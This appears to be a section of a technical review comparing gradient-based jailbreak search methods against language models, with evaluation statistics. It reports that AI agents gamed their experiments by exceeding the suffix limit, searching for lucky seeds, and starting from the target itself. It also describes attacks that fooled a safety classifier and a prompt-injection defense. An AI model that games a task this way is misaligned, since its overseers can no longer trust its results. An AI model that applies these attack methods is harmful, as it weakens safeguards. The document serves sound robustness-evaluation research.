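Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, measured the accuracy of token gradients directly. For each of 20 harmful requests, they picked four suffix positions at random, tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, and recorded the true loss. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens for Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and 128,256 for Llama-3 8B, so Llama-3 alone required more than ten million evaluations. They then compared the ranking of tokens by true loss with the ranking the gradient predicted.

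The measure was rank-biased overlap. For each depth $d$, it computes the share of entries that the top $d$ of both rankings have in common, then takes a weighted average of these shares over all depths. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Model | Gradient order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 |

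Wang and colleagues cite scores above 0.90 for attacks on image models. They explain the contrast by noting that linear predictions are accurate for small changes to pixels, but the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart.

Wang and colleagues also ran full attacks, in which the token gradient made a clear difference, even though these scores make it look useless. They compared GCG with a version that picks its swaps at random but is otherwise similar. The table gives the success rates of both on 200 requests, along with those of functional homotopy, their own attack.

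| Attack | Llama-3 8B, 500 iterations | Llama-3 8B, 1,000 iterations | Llama-2 7B, 500 iterations | Llama-2 7B, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 59.0% | 53.5% | 63.5% |
| Random swaps | 33.5% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Functional homotopy with random swaps | 46.0% | 76.5% | 86.5% | 99.5% |

After 1,000 iterations, GCG led random swaps by 12 points on Llama-3 and 26 points on Llama-2. Another table in the paper gives GCG 69.5% on Llama-2, which would widen the gap. On Mistral and Vicuna, both methods reached at least 98.5% within 500 iterations, so those results don't show which method is better.

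### Why a near-random ranking can still help

The overlap score covers the whole vocabulary, while GCG uses only the top 256 tokens at each position. Rank-biased overlap normally gives more weight to the top of the list, but the random baseline of 0.50 implies that the weights here were almost equal at all depths. Two random orderings of 32,000 tokens would score close to zero if the top were weighted heavily.

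With equal weights, the ranking of the top tokens barely affects the score. Suppose a gradient ranked the best 256 of 32,000 tokens perfectly and ordered the rest at random. That list would be close to ideal for GCG, but the score would be only about 0.535. With Llama-3's larger vocabulary it would be about 0.511, below the 0.517 that Wang and colleagues measured.

The score of 0.506 on Llama-2 is therefore compatible with very different gradients. The gradient might put about 50 of the 256 best tokens on GCG's list, compared with two by chance, and rank the rest at random. A weak correlation across the whole vocabulary would give the same score with only two or three of the best tokens on the list. It would be more useful to measure the share of the best tokens that make the list, or to compare the lowest true loss on the list with the lowest among equally many random tokens. The losses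 that Wang and colleagues recorded would be enough to compute both.

A modest increase in the share of useful swaps can also make a large difference in the final loss. GCG keeps the best of 512 candidates, so it needs only one good swap per batch, and it repeats this process hundreds of times.

### Whether gradients help only marginally

Wang and colleagues conclude that token gradients improve only marginally on random selection, and that the time they take may be better spent on more random swaps. In their setup, a GCG iteration took 85% longer than a random one, so 500 GCG iterations took as long as about 900 random ones. Their closest comparison is between 500 GCG iterations and 1,000 random ones, which slightly favors random swaps.

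This comparison supports them on Llama-3, where random swaps succeeded on 47.0% of requests and GCG on 44.5%, a difference well within the noise for 200 requests. It doesn't support them on Llama-2, where random swaps succeeded on 37.5% even with the extra time, and GCG succeeded on 53.5%.

The 85% figure may not apply elsewhere. Ciosek and colleagues also found that removing the backward pass made GCG 1.5 to 3 times as fast, but *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) says the gradient step takes negligible compute next to 512 candidate evaluations. Where that is true, it is fairer to compare the methods at equal iterations, and GCG performs better on both models in that comparison.

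Other work suggests that the gradient helps only a little. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compares gradient-guided candidate lists with random ones and argues that the gradient adds no significant value. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that random proposals matched GCG on a Qwen model and sometimes beat it. Both papers study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so their results may not carry over to jailbreaks. A gradient-free variant also matches GCG in the 2026 ranking in the next section.

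The value of the token gradient seems to depend on the model and the task. "Marginal" fairly describes its benefit in Wang and colleagues' results on Llama-3 at equal time, but not on Llama-2. An evaluator can't assume that a new model will resemble one or the other, and running both kinds of search takes little extra effort.

### Jailbreaks that GCG missed

Wang and colleagues' own attack, functional homotopy, shows that many of GCG's failures came from its search. The attack first fine-tunes the target model to comply with harmful requests, saving copies along the way. This step uses gradient descent on the model's weights, which are continuous, so it avoids the difficulty of optimizing discrete tokens. The attack then finds a suffix that jailbreaks a weakened copy, uses that suffix as the starting point for a safer copy, and continues until it reaches the original model. At each stage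 it searches by swapping tokens at random.

After 1,000 iterations, functional homotopy succeeded on 76.5% of requests on Llama-3 and 99.5% on Llama-2. On Llama-2, GCG had failed on 73 of the 200 requests and functional homotopy failed on only one, so a working suffix existed for at least 72 of the requests GCG failed on. On Llama-3, a working suffix existed for at least 35 of GCG's 82 failures.

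The comparison of effort is less fair than it looks, because the iteration counts leave out failed attempts on the weakened copies, whose results the attack discards. The point about robustness still holds, because the final suffixes are made of ordinary tokens and work on the unmodified model.

When Wang and colleagues combined their method with GCG's gradient-guided swaps, the success rate was 77.5% on Llama-3 and 99.0% on Llama-2, almost the same as with random swaps. The gradient had raised success on Llama-2 by 26 points when the search started from an arbitrary suffix, but it made almost no difference once the search had good starting points. Most of GCG's failures on Llama-2 were therefore probably due to poor starting points and local minima, and a more accurate gradient might not have been the only way to prevent them.

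### Corrections to the token gradient

Several researchers have tried to improve the ranking itself. *Faster-GCG* blames distance. Its argument is that the linear prediction holds only if token embeddings lie close together, and that in language models they don't. (Closeness is sufficient but not necessary, since a linear loss would make the prediction exact at any distance.) The method therefore adds a penalty to each token's score:

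$$\text{score}(b) = v_b \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(a) + w\, \lVert v_b - v_a \rVert,$$

with $w$ set to 4 or 5. Lower scores are better, so a distant token needs a much better prediction to make the list. This assumes that the gradient is reliable nearby and that distance is a good guide to where it fails. If the best replacement is far away, the penalty may exclude it.

Faster-GCG makes three other changes. It tests tokens in order of their score instead of drawing them at random from a list, it never evaluates the same suffix twice, and it uses a different loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with people judging the replies to 100 requests, GCG succeeded 5% of the time. Faster-GCG succeeded 34% of the time with a tenth of GCG's computation, and 49% with the same computation.

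Removing one change at a time shows which of them mattered:

| Version of Faster-GCG | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34% |
| Without the distance penalty | 20% |
| Without testing in order of score | 26% |
| Without the ban on repeated suffixes | 14% |
| Without the new loss | 28% |

The distance penalty helped, which supports the idea that the gradient's predictions are worse for distant tokens. But the ban on repeats helped more, and it is unrelated to the gradient's accuracy. It stops the search from swapping a token back and forth. The effects of the ordering and the new loss are small enough to be noise in a sample of 100.

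*TAO-Attack* (2026) objects to a related feature of GCG's score. The dot product combines the direction of a swap with its length, so a distant token can outrank a nearer one that is better aligned with the direction that reduces the loss. Its attack ranks tokens by direction first.

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a list of one token would be enough if the gradient predicted losses accurately. Its method keeps the linear ranking but changes the gradient behind it. Each block of a language model computes an update and adds it to the block's input, so the gradient flows back both through the block's computation and through the skip connection, which carries the input forward unchanged. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks. The paper's first correction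 halves the gradient that comes through the block's computation.

Their second correction replaces the gradient at a single token position in one of the model's layers with the direction in which the model's internal state has moved since the attack began. This assumes that the direction of past progress predicts what will lower the loss next.

Both corrections introduce deliberate error, since neither corrected vector is the true gradient of the loss. That can make sense because the attacker needs to predict the effect of fully replacing one token with another. Both corrections assume that a single direction can rank every token, whether near or far from the current one, and that ordinary backpropagation gives the wrong direction.

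The researchers tested their corrections on 100 requests, using lists of four tokens per position and only 20 candidates per step. The match rate is the share of suffixes that made Llama-2-7B-Chat output the exact target string.

| Attack | Match rate | Attack success rate | Time per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 512 candidates | 60% | 44% | 85 minutes |
| GCG, 20 candidates | 54% | 38% | 3 minutes |
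| With the first correction | 72% | 62% | 3 minutes |
| With the second correction | 70% | 59% | 3 minutes |
| With both corrections | 87% | 68% | 3 minutes |

Testing about 25 times as many candidates raised GCG's success rate by only 6 points, while changing the gradient raised it by 30. When the researchers weakened the gradient from the skip connections instead, both rates fell to 0%. These results are strong evidence against the view that token gradients hardly matter, at least on Llama 2 with short candidate lists. They also show that GCG tolerates only limited gradient error, since a bad enough gradient made the attack fail completely on a plainly vulnerable model.

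### The NP-hardness result

Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best input is NP-hard if the attacker can assume nothing about the model's structure. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe no efficient algorithm solves all cases of one.

The proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-hard puzzle. A 3SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and at least one of them must hold. Wang and colleagues convert any such puzzle into a small neural network with one hidden layer. For each clause, the network computes 1 if the input satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't, and it outputs minus the sum of these values. With $k$ clauses, some input gives an output of $-k$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm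 that could efficiently find the input that minimizes the output of any network could therefore efficiently solve every 3SAT puzzle.

This worst-case result rules out an efficient method that works on all models (unless P = NP), but it doesn't show that any particular model is hard to attack. Functional homotopy succeeded on 199 of 200 requests against Llama-2, so that model clearly wasn't. The theorem also concerns how the difficulty grows as inputs get longer, so it gives no estimate of the work needed to find a 20-token suffix.

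The theorem also doesn't help a developer who wants to claim robustness. A model whose jailbreaks are hard to find still has them, and an attacker may find one by luck or by using the model's structure. No efficient attack is likely to find a jailbreak in every model that has one, because such an attack would also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the detection rate for the model and the attack they are using.

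## Head-to-head comparisons of relaxed, straight-through and discrete attacks

An attack's detection rate is hard to measure directly because nobody knows in advance which requests have a working jailbreak. Running several attacks on the same model reveals some of the misses, since a request where one attack succeeds and another fails is a miss for the second. PEZ and GBDA have done badly in nearly every such comparison, but newer relaxed attacks have matched or beaten GCG.

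### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues tested four methods on two tasks. In the harder task, the attacker writes the whole 20-token user message and has to make the model output one exact harmful string. In the easier task, the attacker adds 20 tokens to a harmful request, and any reply that makes a reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The table gives success rates on 100 strings and 100 requests, with the average loss for the strings in parentheses.

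| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact string | Vicuna-7B, any compliant reply | Llama-2-7B-Chat, any compliant reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% (2.9) | 0% (5.0) | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% (2.3) | 0% (4.5) | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% (0.5) | 3% (0.9) | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% (0.1) | 57% (0.3) | 99% | 56% |

PEZ and GBDA failed by a wide margin on Llama 2, with losses at least 15 times GCG's. They did no better when each method optimized one suffix for 25 requests at once. On 100 new requests to Llama 2, GCG's suffix worked for 84%, AutoPrompt's for 35%, PEZ's for 1% and GBDA's for 0%.

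These results don't show that poor gradients caused the failures, because GCG also had far more compute. Each GCG step takes 514 passes through the model (512 candidates, plus one forward and one backward pass), or 257,000 passes in 500 steps. PEZ needs about 16,000 with 16 starting points, as does GBDA if it uses one mixture per start.

A second reason for caution is that attacks can perform very differently even when they use the same gradient. AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in how it chooses which position to change, yet their success rates at eliciting exact strings from Vicuna were 63 percentage points apart.

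### Scores on 19 models

Mazeika and colleagues ran the same four methods on 19 open models with 400 harmful requests and used trained classifiers to determine which attacks succeeded. They also sent each request with no attack. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for eight of the models and the average over all 19.

| Model | No attack | PEZ | GBDA | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
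| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 15.3 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 20.5 | 37.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 14B Chat | 16.5 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 45.3 | 62.9 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.8 | 32.3 | 29.8 | 48.3 | 61.5 |
| Koala 7B | 38.3 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 60.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| R2D2 | 14.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average of 19 models | | 29.0 | 29.8 | 43.7 | 54.3 |

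GCG scored highest of the four on every model, though AutoPrompt tied with it on R2D2. The order of PEZ and GBDA varied by model.

The no-attack column shows how often each model complied with plain requests. PEZ scored below that rate on 11 of the 19 models, and GBDA on 12. Their suffixes made those models less likely to comply, perhaps because a string of unrelated tokens obscures the request. PEZ's 20% success rate on Vicuna is not evidence that the attack sometimes works, because Vicuna complied with 24% of the plain requests. On models such as SOLAR, which complied with most plain requests, the success rates give almost no information about the quality of the search.

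Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 to refuse requests carrying GCG suffixes, and they kept updating the suffixes during training. R2D2 complied with 14.2% of requests when there was no attack, but none of the four gradient attacks succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. An evaluator who relied on those attacks would have underestimated how often the model complies even without an attack. TAP, which uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, succeeded 60.8% of the time.

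### A ranking of 14 methods at equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif produced the most careful ranking of search methods. They gave 14 methods the same loss, suffix length and compute limit of $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per run. The targets were four recent models with 8 to 26 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. They tested each method on 15 harmful instructions with three random seeds for each model, for a total of 180 tasks per method. On each task, they ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

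| Method | Average rank | Description |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | GCG with small changes to how it samples candidates |
| MAC | about 3.5 | GCG with momentum added to the gradient |
| GCG | about 4.5 | The standard version |
| RAL | about 5 | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient |

GBDA and PEZ did much worse than these four and about as well as two beam searches, which build a suffix one token at a time. The beam searches were at a disadvantage because they stop by design after using less than a tenth of the compute. HotFlip, which follows the gradient's prediction without checking the true loss, came last by a significant margin.

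Average ranks differ somewhat by chance even when all the methods are equally good, so Ben-Tov and Sharif computed a critical difference. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

$$\mathrm{CD} = q \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of tasks, and $q$ is a constant that allows for the many pairs under comparison. With $k = 14$, $N = 180$ and $q \approx 3.35$ (the value for a 5% error rate), the critical difference is 1.48 ranks. PAL therefore beats GCG significantly, but only just. MAC doesn't, and GCG and RAL are too close to separate. That last result doesn't prove that GCG and RAL are equally good, since a real difference of one rank would also have gone undetected.

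The formula treats all 180 tasks as independent, though three seeds of the same instruction on the same model probably give similar results. Counting each instruction once per model would leave 60 tasks and raise the critical difference to about 2.6. PAL's lead over GCG would then not be statistically significant.

RAL's result fits the earlier finding that gradients sometimes add little to discrete search. But PAL beat RAL by about two ranks, so the real gradient seems to have helped in this pair. Some of that gap may instead come from the number of candidates tested per step, which is 128 for PAL and 32 for RAL.

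The ranking was largely stable in further tests. At $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, a tenth of the full compute limit, it correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking. The correlation fell to 0.58 only at $10^{16}$ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. PAL ranked first at every limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran the 14 methods on a different problem, planting passages in a search engine's document collection, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the original one.

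GBDA and PEZ might have performed somewhat better with other settings. Both ran with the same settings on all four models, taken from their original papers, which concern other tasks. GBDA had no temperature or learning-rate schedule. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave tuning for each model to future work. A more important limitation for relaxed attacks in general is that their 14 methods include neither ADC nor projected gradient descent.

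### Relaxed attacks that matched or beat GCG

Geisler and colleagues compared projected gradient descent with GBDA and GCG on Vicuna 1.3 7B. After 60 seconds per request, projected gradient descent had succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The comparison used 100 requests, so the four-point lead over GCG could easily be due to chance.

This was a test of speed. In 60 seconds, projected gradient descent completes about 1,700 steps and GCG about 18, far short of its usual 500. Projected gradient descent also gained from processing 25 requests in parallel, and the 60 seconds is each request's share of the total time. GCG's candidates already fill much of a graphics card's memory, and Geisler and colleagues had to halve the number of candidates to 256. These advantages matter to an evaluator with limited hardware, but they don't show which attack finds more jailbreaks in a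 long run.

The comparison with GBDA is more informative about relaxation. Projected gradient descent and GBDA run at almost the same speed, and Geisler and colleagues tried 128 random settings for the former and at least as many for the latter. They tuned both attacks on 50 of the 100 requests later used for evaluation, which may have inflated the results for both. They describe no such tuning for GCG.

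GBDA's 40% is higher than the rates measured earlier on Vicuna, which were 4% for Zou and colleagues and 19% for Mazeika and colleagues. The papers used different versions of Vicuna and different judges (Geisler and colleagues matched strings, which is lenient), but tuning may also account for part of the increase, since the same attack can be stronger or weaker depending on how it is tuned.

ADC has the stronger result. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* compares it with GCG on 520 harmful requests, using the HarmBench classifier as judge.

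| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ (ADC, then GCG if needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Maximum compute relative to GCG | 1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Attacks on Vicuna and Zephyr succeed too easily to distinguish the methods. On Llama 2, ADC beat GCG by 42 points with slightly less compute, averaging 11 minutes per request to GCG's 21. On R2D2, ADC succeeded 26.5% of the time, while GCG had succeeded on none of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, the kind used to test ADC. ADC's continuous search over token mixtures therefore found real token strings that the usual discrete search had missed.

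However, ADC runs 16 starting points for up to 5,000 steps each and stops as soon as one works, whereas GCG follows a single suffix for 500 steps. If one start had a 20% chance of success and the starts were independent, at least one of 16 would succeed 97% of the time. The ADC experiments don't include a version of GCG with its compute divided among several starts, so we can't tell from them how much of the 42 points comes from the relaxation. ADC also depends on heavy momentum, which standard GCG doesn't use.

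Soft-GCG has the weakest evidence of the three. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reports that Soft-GCG ran about 33 times faster than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The experiments used few suffixes and a lenient judge, so they justify testing Soft-GCG properly but don't establish that it finds as many real jailbreaks as GCG.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues compared 33 published attacks and then had AI agents try to improve on them. Each agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, received the code and results of the published attacks. It wrote a new algorithm to search for suffixes, ran it under a fixed compute limit, looked at the loss and tried again, for about 100 rounds.

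For the main comparison, each attack had to find a 15-token input that would make a model output 10 tokens chosen at random. The prompt contained only this input, with no harmful request. Panfilov and colleagues regard the task as achievable because the input is longer than the target and could, for instance, tell the model to repeat the target. A high loss therefore reflects a weak search rather than a robust model. They also removed any jailbreak-specific parts of the attacks, such as losses that suppress refusals.

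The table gives the average loss on held-out targets after $10^{17}$ operations, for three of the five models and for all five together. "Tuned" means that the attack's settings were adjusted on Qwen-2.5-7B using 100 trials of Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. The last row is one of the two agent-designed attacks with the lowest overall average.

| Attack | Type | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | All five models |
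|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Discrete | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent | Relaxed | 7.12 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| ADC | Relaxed | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | Relaxed | 11.17 | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Straight-through | 11.98 | 10.86 | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| GCG, tuned | Discrete | 5.32 | 3.05 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned | Relaxed | 5.24 | 10.89 | 1.27 | 6.03 |
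| Claude's version 82 | Relaxed | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

The losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, a model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4, so PEZ and GBDA ended up worse than uniform guessing on Llama 2.

GCG, projected gradient descent and ADC performed almost equally well on average, although their ranking varied by model. Tuning made far more difference than the choice among the three. It lowered GCG's loss on all five models. It also helped ADC on Qwen, the model on which Optuna tuned the settings, but made ADC worse on the other four. Good settings for ADC seem to depend more on the model than those for GCG, which is a drawback for evaluators who take an attack's settings from a paper.

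Some published rankings did not hold in this comparison. Faster-GCG succeeded about seven times as often as GCG in its own paper, but averaged about 10.8 here. The difference may come from the task, the settings or the implementation.

The agents' best attack on Qwen, version 82, was a relaxation that combines ADC with two changes. The first weakens the gradient through each block's computation relative to the skip connection, a milder form of the correction that Li, Guo and colleagues had proposed for GCG. The second sums the losses of the restarts, so that the effective learning rate no longer depends on the number of restarts. After Claude had tried 46 variants with different settings, the loss was 0.116 on the training targets, a probability of about 0.89 per token, and still below 0.3 on held-out targets.

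In an independent run, another model, Kimi K2.6, also arrived at ADC with the weakened gradient and reached a held-out loss of 0.24. Both agents started from the same library of attacks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had started from scratch. When Claude started from only GCG, its best training loss was 2.12.

Version 82 isn't the best attack on every model. On Llama 2 its loss was 4.49, slightly worse than untuned GCG's and much worse than tuned GCG's 3.05, even though Claude had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

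### The straight-through version of ADC

Claude also tried ADC with a straight-through estimator and got a loss of 11.9, compared with 0.116. This is not decisive evidence against straight-through gradients because the comparison is very uneven. Claude ran only one straight-through version, never adjusted its settings, and also introduced a new temperature schedule in it.

Other one-off changes to ADC failed just as badly, though none of them used a straight-through step. A different rule for limiting the mixtures gave a loss of 12.1, and updates that used only the sign of the gradient gave 10.7. Summing the losses of the restarts also looked like a failure at first, with a loss of 9.1 after three variants, but it later became part of version 82. A loss of 11.9 on the first attempt could therefore come from either a bad idea or a good idea with the wrong learning rate.

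One agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, started the search from the target itself, which fit in the input. The loss on held-out targets was 0.04. Panfilov and colleagues excluded this version because it exploits the task and is no use for jailbreaking. But it shows that inputs with very low loss existed on Qwen, where GCG, starting from random tokens, averaged 7.62.

### Results on a safeguard and a hardened model

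Panfilov and colleagues also tested the approach on two models built for security. One of them, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, is an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages by whether they violate a safety policy. The attack adds 30 tokens meant to make the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message as safe. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best attack from Claude succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published attack, the corrected version of GCG from Li, Guo and colleagues.

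Discrete search did best here. The 80% attack is GCG with three additions: it can merge several good swaps into one step, periodically changes a few tokens at random to escape local minima, and tests fewer candidates as the run goes on. A separate run produced a different discrete attack, which reached 75% (an appendix still gives 40% for it). Early in that run, Claude tried ADC, then switched to discrete methods, which reached lower losses.

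The 80% is probably somewhat too high, because Panfilov and colleagues report whichever of Claude's attacks did best on those same 40 requests. They chose the best of 33 published attacks in the same way, though, and a gap of 13 requests out of 40 is large. They also had to discard some of Claude's later versions because, when it ran out of real improvements, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds, and start each run from the previous run's best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks didn't work on new requests.

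Relaxed attacks did best on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The attacker adds 20 tokens to such a document and has to make the model print a particular word. Two attacks based on ADC, one from Claude and one from Kimi, succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned published attack. The agents had developed both on random targets with smaller models, so the result doesn't depend on tuning to Meta-SecAlign. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's attack succeeded 92% of the time and Claude's 84%.

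These runs fed tokens directly to the model and didn't check that each suffix would yield the same tokens after conversion to text and back. Some of the successful suffixes may therefore fail for an attacker who can send only text.

### How the findings fit together

The comparisons conflict less than their headline results suggest. PEZ and GBDA trail GCG in every study that tested all three, on both jailbreaks and random strings, with or without equal compute. Evaluators should therefore give little weight to PEZ and GBDA failures at default settings. The results don't support extending that judgment to all relaxed attacks, because ADC and projected gradient descent, which Ben-Tov and Sharif left out, performed about as well as GCG when Panfilov and colleagues ran them at equal compute.

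The size of ADC's advantage is still in doubt. ADC beat GCG by 42 points on jailbreaks in its own paper, but at default settings it was no better on average on random targets in *Claudini*. Apart from the difference in task, ADC responded poorly to tuning on Qwen, which suggests it may be better suited to the settings its own researchers chose.

The results for gradient-free search are harder to reconcile. RAL performed about as well as GCG on jailbreaks, but the gradient-free methods in *Claudini* all had average losses above 10. RAL wasn't among them, so the difference could be due to the methods. Gradients might also be more useful for random targets than for a phrase of agreement, which a model is already fairly likely to produce. Nobody has run RAL on both tasks.

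### Which comparisons isolate the estimator

A researcher would have to change only the gradient estimator to show that it caused an attack's failure. Most of the comparisons above change several things at once.

| Comparison | Change in the gradient | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG and AutoPrompt, Zou and colleagues | None | How the search chooses a position |
| GCG and PEZ, Zou and colleagues | Token gradient or straight-through | Testing of swaps, compute, number of starts |
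| PAL and RAL, Ben-Tov and Sharif | Real gradient or random numbers | 128 or 32 candidates per step |
| Projected gradient descent and GBDA, Geisler and colleagues | Mixing weights adjusted directly or through a noisy softmax | Control of the mixture's spread, variable length, restarts from the best suffix |
| ADC and GCG, *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* | Gradient at a mixture or at real tokens | 16 starts or one, momentum, schedule, testing of swaps |
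| ADC with and without straight-through, Panfilov and colleagues | Straight-through or exact gradient of the mixture | Temperature schedule, weakened gradient, 46 tuned variants or none |

PAL and RAL come closest to a clean test, together with the experiments in the previous section that replaced GCG's gradient with a predicted one or picked swaps at random. All of these use discrete search, where the gradient only proposes candidates, so they can't show how much harm a biased gradient does in PEZ, where the gradient determines every move.

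The best available comparison of relaxed attacks is between projected gradient descent and GBDA. Both had similar tuning, and the choice of relaxation probably explains much of the gap between them, because variable length and spread control contribute little. But that choice affects the objective as well as the gradient's bias and variance, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

A clean test of the straight-through estimator would take little new code. A researcher could start from ADC and change only the forward pass, so that the model receives the rounded tokens and the gradient at those tokens updates the mixture. Both versions would keep the same restarts, momentum and schedule, and get the same number of tuning trials on the same models. Version 82 had 46 tuning trials, while the straight-through version has had none. Random targets would suit the test because good inputs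 are known to exist for them.

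## How much evidence a failed attack gives

A ranking of attacks helps an evaluator choose which ones to run, but how far to trust a null result depends on the attack's detection rate.

### From detection rate to belief

Write $d$ for the detection rate. If a jailbreak exists for some request, the attack misses it with probability $1-d$. If none exists, the attack is certain to find none, provided someone reads each apparent success before counting it. A null result therefore favors "no jailbreak exists" by a factor of

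$$\frac{P(\text{null result} \mid \text{no jailbreak})}{P(\text{null result} \mid \text{jailbreak})} = \frac{1}{1-d}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that no jailbreak exists becomes $1/(2-d)$.

| Detection rate | Factor | Belief in robustness, from 50% | Belief in robustness, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
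| 3.1% | 1.03 | 50.8% | 10.3% |
| 11.1% | 1.12 | 52.9% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| 88% | 8.3 | 89.3% | 48.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.0% | 91.7% |

The two lowest rates were measured on real attacks, as the Vicuna case below explains. If either attack fails, an evaluator learns almost nothing about whether the model can be jailbroken. Even when an attack that finds half of all jailbreaks fails, the odds that no jailbreak exists only double.

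The last column matters because an even prior is generous. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the published defenses they examined, so an evaluator might reasonably start with a 10% probability that a defense is robust. If an attack that detects 88% of jailbreaks then finds none, the defense is still slightly less likely than not to be robust.

After an attack fails, the probability that the model is robust depends on the prior probability as well as the attack's detection rate. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) search for the input that produced a given output, using a relaxed attack called SODA that finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 iterations. They infer from a failed search for a four-token input, "with 90% confidence", that any input behind the output has some other length. But the 90% is how often the search succeeds when a four-token input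 exists. A failed search multiplies the odds against such an input by 10, which raises the probability that none exists from 50% to 90.9%. Someone who began 99% sure that a four-token input existed should still be about 91% sure that it does.

### Success rates on other models

Evaluators often defend an attack by citing its success rate on other models. That figure combines two quantities. If a share $v$ of requests has a jailbreak within the threat model, then

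$$\text{success rate} = v \times d.$$

A 50% success rate could come from an attack that finds every jailbreak on a model where half the requests have one, or from an attack that finds half the jailbreaks on a model where every request has one. Since $v$, the share of requests that have a jailbreak, can't exceed 1, the success rate is a lower bound on the detection rate, but only for the same model and task.

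*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) shows that a detection rate measured on one model can be badly wrong for another. It reports 30 attacks on 10 models, all run with the same software and judge. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 15 of the 30 never succeeded, but another succeeded 82% of the time. Suppose an evaluator had run only those 15 failed attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, assumed a 50% detection rate for each, and treated their misses as independent. Each failure would have doubled the odds that the model was robust, multiplying them by 32,768 in total.

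In a known-solution test, the evaluator avoids the ambiguity by running the attack on tasks where a successful input is known to exist. For those tasks, $v = 1$, so the success rate equals the detection rate.

### The Vicuna case

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used such a test to interpret the failure of their own attacks. They tried to make chat models produce toxic words, one to three tokens long, at the end of ordinary conversations. The attacker could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question. They ran ARCA as well as GBDA. ARCA is a discrete search similar to GCG that works through the positions from left to right and averages token gradients over several random substitutions.

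| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna is a version of LLaMA trained further to prevent harmful output. The drop from 61% to 8% may mean that this training worked, but it may also mean that the training made the remaining solutions harder for ARCA to find.

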